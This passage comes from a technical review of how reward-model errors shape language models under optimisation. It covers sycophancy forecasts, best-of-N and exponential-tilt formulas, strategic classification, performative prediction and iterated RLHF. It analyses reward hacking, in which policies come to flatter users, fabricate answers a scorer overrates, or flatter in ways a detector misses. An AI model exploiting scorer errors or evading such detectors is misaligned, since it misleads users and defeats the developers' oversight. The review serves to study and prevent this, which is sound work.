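With the second set of scores, flattery falls at first, returns to its starting level at about t = 1.6, and then comes to dominate. At t = 5, a flattering answer that scores 3 has a weight of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, while a corrective answer has a weight of about 12. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite pattern, in which rare high-scoring corrections reverse an early rise in flattery.

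The exact rule predicts the correct sign at every t, but only if the auditor's sample includes the rare answers. An auditor who collects 64 flattering answers has a 53% chance of finding none that score 3. In that case, the rule would predict 0.9% flattery at t = 5, when the true figure is 99.7%.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the optimised policy moves. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another. At t = 5, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats with the first set of scores and 6.9 with the second, which gives about 2 and about 950 samples. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not guarantees. At 20 nats, each prompt would need nearly 500 million samples.

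The exp(KL) rule limits how much optimisation a developer can forecast from base-policy samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 8,192 answers per prompt to compute the reweighted policy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under this rule, that many samples can support forecasts up to about 9 nats of KL divergence.

Sampling again during training would help predict the direction of change. At any tilt strength t, the rate at which a behaviour changes as t increases equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy. Comparing means on fresh samples therefore gives the right sign for the next small step, even where the original comparison would be wrong.

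### The formula for best-of-N

Let U(y) be the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie, y wins against the other N − 1 draws with probability U(y)^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, best-of-N multiplies its base probability by N × U(y)^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues use this to show that

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas the exponential rule describes an ideal that training may not reach. Because U^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) × log U), best-of-N is also an exponential reweighting, with log U as the reward and N − 1 as the tilt strength.

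Ties need a different formula, which matters for verifiers that output only 0 or 1. In the first flattery example, all flattering answers tie for first place, and the formula for untied scores would put their share at 160% at N = 16. The correct probability that the winner comes from a tied group is F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F is the share of answers scoring no higher than the group and F⁻ is the share scoring lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) quotes this expression from earlier work. For the flattery example, the formula gives a flattery rate of 1 − 0.9^N, which is 57% at N = 8 and 81% at N = 16.

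The change in flattery also switches sign under best-of-N as N grows. With the rare flattering answers that score 3, flattery falls from 10% to 1.2% at N = 2, rises back above 10% at N = 106, and reaches 63% at N = 1,000.

Best-of-N depends only on how the scorer ranks answers. If those rare answers scored 0.6 instead of 3, the best-of-N figures would stay the same, but exponential reweighting would not raise flattery above 10% until t reached about 46. An audit meant to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning should therefore report the size of score differences as well as the ranking.

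### How biased comparisons create a reward gap

The covariance rule starts from a given reward. Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user back to the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

The bias, B, is the log-odds that annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it, averaged over all such pairs of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If human preferences fit that model, and the reward model learns them perfectly from unlimited data, B therefore equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers. A positive B means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

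A simple win rate can mislead because agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections in 60% of comparisons, while the other 5%, perhaps because they are dangerous, lose 99.99% of the time. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.08, so its mean reward is lower. Shapira and colleagues prove that the win rate can be arbitrarily close to 100% while the mean reward gap is still negative.

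Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. In that case, if ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these preference probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap, which corresponds to annotators preferring agreement about 56% of the time in every pair. The paper shows that the allowance for error is necessary by constructing a set of four answers for which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward model's gap is −0.07.

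Annotators might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but a developer could easily check it, since it requires only a second group of raters.

### What Shapira and colleagues measured

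The test of how often real reward models favour agreement used factual questions from an existing sycophancy dataset. In some prompts the user suggests an answer while admitting doubt, and in others the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 with a system prompt to support the user's stance and 64 with a system prompt to put factual accuracy first. They used two models to write the responses so that the results would not depend on the tendencies of one. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

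The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across datasets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar problem using a different measure. When users suggested wrong answers, every reward model it tested favoured agreement more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

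These figures don't isolate a preference for agreement. The two system prompts probably changed tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might simply be rewarding the more encouraging style. They did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement is also not always a mistake. For example, one of their prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

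They then tested whether the measured gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a separate model, fine-tuned from Llama 3, using the same reward model for selection. As N increased, the share of prompts with a sycophantic answer rose where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

This is encouraging because the responses used for measurement came from different models and unusual instructions, yet the gap between the two groups of answers apparently carried over to ordinary answers from another policy. But the covariance formula for best-of-N is an identity, so the experiment could fail only if the prompted responses were a poor substitute for that policy's own answers, or if the mean gap misrepresented the top of the score range. The result is also an average over two large groups of prompts, so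 it does not show how often the sign was right for a single prompt.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version further trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found a higher sycophancy rate after PPO. They do not identify the reward model used in that training, so readers cannot compare the rise with the gap for that reward model. Their other measurements do not clearly predict a rise either. The reward models they audited gave higher scores to correction on most prompts, so a net increase in sycophancy would require larger changes on the remaining prompts. The comparison fits the common view that preference training encourages sycophancy, as in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, but it does not test the forecast.

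### Does training reach the optimum?

The exponential formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum of reward minus a KL penalty. Some developers use no penalty, and many stop training early. Some algorithms also change the objective. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that as the policy concentrates on one answer, the spread shrinks and the KL penalty loses weight relative to the reward. The effective tilt strength therefore increases during training, contrary to forecasts that assume a fixed t.

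In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested the exponential form on policies trained with reinforcement learning. A policy's log-ratio for an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. If the exponential form is exact, the log-ratio of a policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the log-ratios of policies trained on each reward separately, up to a constant for each prompt. The researchers combined the separately trained policies in this way and compared the result with a policy trained directly on the combined reward.

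For reward models, the combination recovered 78–108% of the reward gained by direct training. In a maths experiment that rewarded both correctness and length, it came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average response length. On simpler programmatic rewards, such as vocabulary diversity, the combination underestimated the change until the researchers rescaled it, because those training methods discard the size of the reward. Most of these experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters.

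The results suggest that the formula is a useful approximation to real training, at least for ordinary changes in behaviour. But the method starts from already-trained policies, so it does not show that samples from the base policy alone would have given the same forecasts. Hamidieh and colleagues also note that they have not tested it on rare failures missing from their samples.

In one of their measurements, the log-ratios of 20 policies varied in about half as many effective directions as the 20 rewards did. This clearly departed from the exact optimum, where the two numbers should match at a common tilt strength because each policy's log-ratio is proportional to its reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Different rewards pushed the model towards some of the same changes, so a behaviour might spread even though it has little covariance with the reward that the developer is auditing.

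### Behaviours missing from the starting policy

Reweighting can make a rare answer common, but it cannot create one with zero probability. In practice, a behaviour that never appears in the auditor's sample is just as hard to forecast, because the auditor cannot estimate its covariance with the reward.

Whether sycophancy satisfies this assumption depends on its form. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, from pretraining to release. They measured how the models' answers to multiple-choice questions changed when a user or another source named a wrong option. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt.

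However, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept those they had strongly favoured. The released models gave up over half of the answers they had favoured only slightly. In the Tulu 3 family, the tendency to give in was strongest immediately after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later preference training reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage.

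A forecast of what reinforcement learning will do should therefore use samples from the model that enters it, usually the fine-tuned one. An auditor who sampled a pretrained model could correctly predict how preference training changes deference to a claim in the prompt, but would see too few cases of the model giving in to predict how training changes that behaviour. The covariance rule also cannot explain behaviour that supervised fine-tuning introduces, since that stage does not optimise a reward.

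### Errors in detecting the behaviour

The rule predicts the change in whatever the label measures. Suppose a detector flags 90% of sycophantic answers and 10% of the others, and its errors are unrelated to reward within each group. The predicted change then has the right sign and is exactly 80% of the true change. But if the detector mistakes a warm tone for agreement, and the reward model scores warm answers higher, the rule can predict a rise in sycophancy when only the tone will change.

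Even an accurate count of changed answers can support the wrong conclusion. Yao and colleagues measured separately how strongly a model initially favours its answer and how far a user's claim moves it. Later training made the initial preference about 2 to 20 times stronger. Released models therefore changed their answers less often when the prompt contained a wrong claim, although in several model families the claim moved them at least as much as it had before that training. A forecast of fewer changed answers could come true even if the model remained just as responsive to the user's opinion. The count is still the relevant measure for someone who only reads the final answer.

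The detector matters even more if developers use it to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change to the optimised policy that stops flattery from rising is to subtract a penalty of

max(0, (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of each flattering answer. In the first flattery example, the penalty is 0.5 at every tilt strength. In the second, it is zero at t = 1 and 1.58 at t = 5, so a penalty chosen under weak pressure would fail under strong pressure. Applying it also makes the detector part of the scorer, and the policy can then learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

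### Prompts that share parameters

The formula treats every prompt as a separate problem. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt can change the answers to another.

Suppose flattery scores 1 point more than correction on half the prompts and 0.5 less on the other half. Flattery starts at 10% on both types. At t = 1, the formula predicts 23% on the first type and 6% on the second. If the network cannot tell the two types apart and must flatter equally often on both, its optimum depends on the average gap of 0.25, which gives 12% on both. The formula therefore predicts a fall on the second type when flattery actually rises, so it gets the direction wrong for half the prompts even with perfect measurements of every score.

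Larger networks can distinguish many kinds of prompt, so a real model will fall somewhere between these two cases. The best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues cannot show where a model falls or whether training reaches the optimum, because it selects among responses to each prompt separately and leaves the parameters unchanged. Testing either assumption requires a forecast before reinforcement learning and a measurement on each group of prompts afterwards. Shapira and colleagues' only comparison involving reinforcement learning reports a single rate for all prompts together.

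## How a scorer in use changes the data it is tested on

As training changes the policy, samples from the base policy become a poorer guide to what it now produces. Banks, schools and governments have a similar problem when they score people, because people change their behaviour once a score affects them. Economists and computer scientists have therefore built models in which the data depend on the scorer in use. These models show how an audit on old data can mislead and when retraining the scorer on new data helps.

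### Early arguments in economics

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in historical data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy in force. Past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises, perhaps because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products and hire more workers. If a government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms learn to expect it and no longer hire more workers in response. Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and work out the new behaviour from that.

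In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary both drills pupils for a test and teaches them to reason, because she cares about both. A bonus for test scores makes an hour of drilling worth more to her, so she spends less time on reasoning. An employer who cannot measure an important task may therefore do best to pay no bonus. Before the bonus, the teachers with the best test scores may well have been the best teachers overall, so an audit would have found test scores to be a good measure of teaching, but that correlation can disappear once pay depends on scores.

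### Scoring as a game

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model scoring as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each input a 1 (accept) or a −1 (reject). Contestant has an input x and may change it to Δ(x) at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to match the true label of the original x as often as possible. Contestant wants to maximise f(Δ(x)) minus the cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant facing rejection switches to the lowest-cost input that f accepts if that cost is below 2, and otherwise keeps x.

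Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, but parents who learn that books count can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that households own between 0 and 200 books, evenly spread, and that the children who deserve a place are those whose households originally owned at least 100. If each book costs 0.04 and a place is worth 2, families will buy up to 50 books to get in.

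| Books required for admission | Wrong decisions on old data | Wrong decisions after families respond |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 25% |
| 150 | 25% | 0% |

An auditor with only the old data would choose the worse rule. But under the better rule, families with 100 to 150 books must buy more to get a place that their children already deserve.

Jury can find good rules efficiently when costs are separable, which roughly means that each input has a value and Contestant's cost of changing one input into another is the difference between their values. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost function for spammers. The method beat a standard classifier even when there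 was little gaming and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

A KL penalty acts much like a manipulation cost, because an exploit that the base policy rarely produces needs a larger score advantage before the optimised policy favours it.

Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where Jury keeps the classifier private and Contestant has to estimate it from samples. This is closer to reinforcement learning, where the policy usually gets only scores. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

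### Stable scorers and optimal scorers

Data can also change when nobody is gaming the scorer. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict.

They describe this influence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from using a scorer with parameters θ. The performative risk of a scorer is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

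PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ).

An ordinary audit measures the loss on data from whatever scorer was in use when the auditors collected them.

A scorer is *performatively optimal* if no other scorer has lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other scorer on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same scorer.

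Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. We adapt their example to lending. Half of a bank's applicants look risky and half look safe. The bank's model predicts that a risky applicant will default with probability 0.5 + θ and a safe one with probability 0.5 − θ. Because the predictions affect interest rates, the true probabilities also depend on θ. They are 0.7 + 0.2θ for risky applicants and 0.3 − 0.2θ for safe ones. The table shows the average squared error of three models on three sets of data.

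| Model | Data from before any model was in use | Data collected while θ = 0.25 was in use | Data from the model's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 (best fit to the old data) | 0.2100 | 0.1900 | 0.1940 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.2278 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

On the old data, the three models rank in the reverse of their order in use. Current data don't fully solve the problem either. If the bank uses the stable model and audits the alternatives on current data, the optimal model looks the worst of the three.

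The optimal model has the lowest error, but it is not the best calibrated. It predicts that 83% of risky applicants will default, and only 77% do. Its exaggerated predictions lower its error by pushing interest rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. Applicants who look risky end up worse off, but performative risk doesn't include that harm.

### When repeated retraining settles down

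Many organisations respond to shifting data by retraining at regular intervals. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges when the data do not react too strongly to the scorer. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure how far the data move with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

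Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and let L limit how fast its gradient can change as either the parameters or the data vary. If two scorers are each retrained on the data they produce, the difference between the new scorers is at most ε × L/γ times the difference between the original ones. When ε is less than γ/L, this factor is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the scorer closer to a single stable point.

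For example, suppose a school refits the weight w that it gives to the number of books at home. The best weight would be 1 if families ignored the rule. But the more weight the school gives to books, the more unread books families buy, and the lower the best weight becomes. The school's next weight is w′ = 1 − 0.5w if each unit of weight lowers the best weight by 0.5, and w′ = 1 − 1.5w if each unit lowers it by 1.5.

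| Round | w′ = 1 − 0.5w | w′ = 1 − 1.5w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −1.625 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 3.438 |

With the weaker response, the distance from the stable weight of 2/3 halves in every round. With the stronger one, the stable weight is 0.4, but each round multiplies the school's distance from it by 1.5, and the school swings between rewarding families for owning books and penalising them.

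The condition is tight in that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Sometimes no stable point exists. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and every prediction is wrong.

Even when retraining converges, the stable scorer may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the stable and optimal scorers is at most proportional to ε, provided the loss changes at a limited rate as the data vary.

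Reward models do not fit these assumptions well. A neural network's loss is usually not strongly convex in its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map in terms of the network's predictions instead. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same scorer always produces the same data, but a policy's next outputs depend on what it has already learned. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses an extension that fits policy training better, in which the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the model.

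Harder optimisation also makes a policy more sensitive to small changes in the scorer. In the earlier example, scorer P scores a rare fabricated answer at 1.2. Lowering that score to 1.1 reduces the share of fabricated answers by 1.4 percentage points at tilt strength 10, by 13 points at strength 20 and by 75 points at strength 40. There is therefore less reason to expect repeated retraining to stabilise when developers optimise hard against each new reward model.

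### Telling gaming from improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' game, changing the input never changes the true label. In practice it can, as when students respond to an exam by studying and learn something. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change an improvement if it acts on features that cause the outcome, and gaming if it acts on features that only correlate with it. They argue that designing a scorer to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

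The school example shows why observed data are not enough. Suppose half of all households have many books. In those households, 80% of children do well at school, compared with 40% in the others. Two explanations fit these data equally well. Children may learn from the books, or educated parents may buy more books and also help more with homework, while the books themselves make no difference.

Suppose the school admits only children from homes with many books, and every family responds by buying them. If books cause learning, 80% of the admitted children will do well, as the audit suggested. If they don't, the figure falls to 60%, the average for all children. The auditor couldn't learn which to expect by collecting more data of the same kind.

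An audit of a reward model on existing answers has the same limitation, so auditors may need to add answers they have altered, such as the padded ones mentioned earlier.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two other ways researchers have gained causal knowledge. They have experimented indirectly by varying the rule during use, and they have treated published classifiers as instrumental variables. A change in a published rule gives people a reason to change their behaviour that has nothing to do with their ability. If their outcomes then improve, the behaviour probably affects them. Both approaches are limited to regression and depend on assumptions about the causal structure.

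Miller and colleagues warn that treating every response as gaming can make classifiers too conservative. They add that the distinction between gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement.

### A field experiment in Kenya

If the scored behaviour has no effect on the outcome, a designer who only wants accurate scores needs to know how much people will change their behaviour, but doesn't need a full causal model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this change in a preregistered experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled the digital credit apps common in Kenya, which decide whether to lend based partly on how people use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app guessed characteristics such as income and paid people according to its guesses.

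Participants answered a survey when they enrolled, which gave the researchers the true values. The app then recorded when people called, texted and used other apps, but not what they said. Some weeks showed participants' natural habits, because they had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people.

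The researchers converted these responses into costs. In their model, changing a behaviour by some amount costs c/2 times the square of that amount, so someone who earns b for each unit of the behaviour will change it by b/c. Using these costs, the researchers can search for the scoring rule with the lowest error after people have responded, which they call strategy-robust. For comparison, they used LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors.

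The LASSO rule for predicting income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The estimated cost of changing calls was about 17 times that of changing texts, so the robust rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents.

In the final phase, participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The rule that set the payment and whether the participant could see it were both chosen at random. Participants who could see the rule also got a calculator that showed how different behaviour would change their payment. The table gives each rule's root mean squared error in dollars; the average payment was about $3.

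| | Income: LASSO | Income: robust | All three targets: LASSO | All three targets: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Predicted, with the rule disclosed | 4.66 | 3.83 | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Actual, with the rule hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Actual, with the rule disclosed | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across the three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity), LASSO did slightly better than the robust rule in an audit on natural behaviour. The model with manipulation costs correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better once people knew the rules. Its predictions of the size of the errors were less accurate: it overestimated LASSO's error for income by $0.79 and underestimated it for the three targets together by $0.59.

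Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 8% higher than the hidden LASSO rule's. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports increases of 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

The experiment supports the general method better than the exact predictions. The income comparison used only 91 participant-weeks with the disclosed LASSO rule and 74 with the disclosed robust rule. People who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged, but both estimates were too noisy to rule out no change. Three-feature rules based on phone use explained less than 2% of the variation in income or intelligence to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Participants also had only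 a week to respond to each offer, whereas borrowers may have years to learn how a lender's rule works.

Measuring the costs of changing behaviour by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also surveyed 177 people, including academics and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* compares income rules built on survey costs with those built on measured costs. According to the researchers' model, survey costs would deliver about 80% of the improvement over LASSO that measured costs would when the rule is disclosed, but none of the improvement for rules that predict intelligence.

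Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a designer who ignores manipulation costs and simply retrains, using settings chosen to show how badly this can go.

| Scoring rule | Loss on natural behaviour | Loss after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust | 9.2 | 1.94 |

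Retraining eventually almost matched the robust rule, but the early rounds were disastrous. It worked only because the designer kept the data from every earlier round. With data from the latest round alone, the retrained rule never stopped switching between high and low weights on the most easily manipulated behaviour.

### Retraining reward models on new outputs

Developers of language models can retrain their reward models too. In iterated RLHF, they optimise a policy against a reward model, collect new human comparisons of the policy's answers, train a new reward model on those comparisons and optimise again. This could reduce the overoptimisation that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes for a fixed reward model.

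Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a trusted reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation became less severe with each iteration, as the new reward models came closer to the trusted one. The improvements began to level off after three iterations, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, but it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

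Retraining helps because optimisation makes exploits common enough for judges to see. Under the base policy, scorer P's fabricated answer is so rare that a sample of 500 answers would probably miss it. After optimisation at tilt strength 20, a sample of the same size would contain about 75 fabricated answers. The judges would mark them down, and the next reward model could learn to do the same. Restarting from the base policy also discards behaviour learned from the earlier reward model, which may explain why restarting was robust.

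Retraining the reward model on the latest comparisons repairs only the errors that already appear in the policy's answers. The reward model may next overrate a kind of answer that the policy rarely gives, perhaps once in 100,000 samples, and the latest comparisons are unlikely to include it. Old errors can also return. Once the policy stops fabricating, new samples contain few fabricated answers, so a reward model trained only on those samples may start to overrate fabrication again. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping earlier comparisons in the training data. They should also test each new reward model on answers from both the current policy and earlier ones, and recheck verifiers during training, since their error rates can shift too.

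Retraining also cannot correct the judges. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the trusted reward model is right by definition, so every new comparison brings the next reward model closer to the truth. But human judges who prefer flattery will still prefer it in the next round, and a reward model that learns their preferences more accurately will reward flattery more reliably.

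## Reward model benchmarks compared with the policies trained on them

Researchers can test whether a benchmark predicts behaviour by scoring several reward models on it, optimising a policy against each one, and comparing the benchmark scores with the policies' results. Human judges are too expensive to use throughout optimisation, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a trusted reward model instead, and Wolf and colleagues later did the same.

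### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues called their trusted model the gold reward model and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

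Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × d.

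If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to N of about 200 billion, which no developer would reach. A modest change in β can therefore determine whether overoptimisation matters in practice.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across sizes, so only β fell as reward models grew. This let them predict the peak gold score from the size of the reward model. More training data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

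Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and report that the formula predicted the new results accurately.

A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is better for auditors than the one-bad-answer example, where the peak depended heavily on the base policy. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, both fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

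They also tested loss on held-out comparisons, a measure close to a static audit. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. The results at N = 1,000 only weakly supported this.

The curves come from a family of reward models that share an architecture and a source of labels, and fitting them requires many optimisation runs. The curves also do not account for any difference between the gold reward model and what people want. A developer who downloads a reward model has no such family to extrapolate from and usually knows only its benchmark score.

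### Correlations across a wide range of reward models

Several later studies tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the behaviour of the policy trained on it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created reward models with known amounts of label noise. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected votes from the public. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used maths problems with known answers. *RewardBench 2* has the largest sample.

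| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Stand-in for true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, trained with different shares of reversed labels | Best-of-N and PPO | Each of the 10 in turn |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 strong public models | DPO | 12,190 human votes |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 public models used for maths | Best-of-N and PPO | Correct answers |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | Best-of-N and PPO | Standard tests of language models |

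Wen and colleagues treated each of their ten reward models in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, and optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each proxy. Their outcome measure was the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the true reward itself with the same settings.

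The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results, as expected from the error-regret mismatch described earlier. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

If the only errors were the normally distributed noise described earlier, accuracy would be much more informative. It would determine s, the share of each extra point of score that is true quality:

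accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

In this model, about 35% of each extra point is real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. True reward never falls in the model, but Wen and colleagues found cases where it did. When they measured true reward with a reward model trained on clean labels, best-of-N hardly ever reduced it. When they instead used a reward model trained with 15% of its labels reversed, true reward eventually fell for almost every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group.

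*RewardBench 2* reports a stronger correlation for best-of-N. Its prompts typically come with one correct and three incorrect answers, and a reward model gets credit only for ranking the correct one first. The researchers also used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training, on seven standard tests. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. But the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less, so their correlation would probably be lower.

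The PPO results were more complicated. Every run started from the same Tulu model, which had an average test score of 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models used in PPO | Benchmark score | Average test score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 good ones from the Tulu line, trained on matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 poor ones from the Tulu line | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| 2 from the Tulu line, trained on different prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |
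| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

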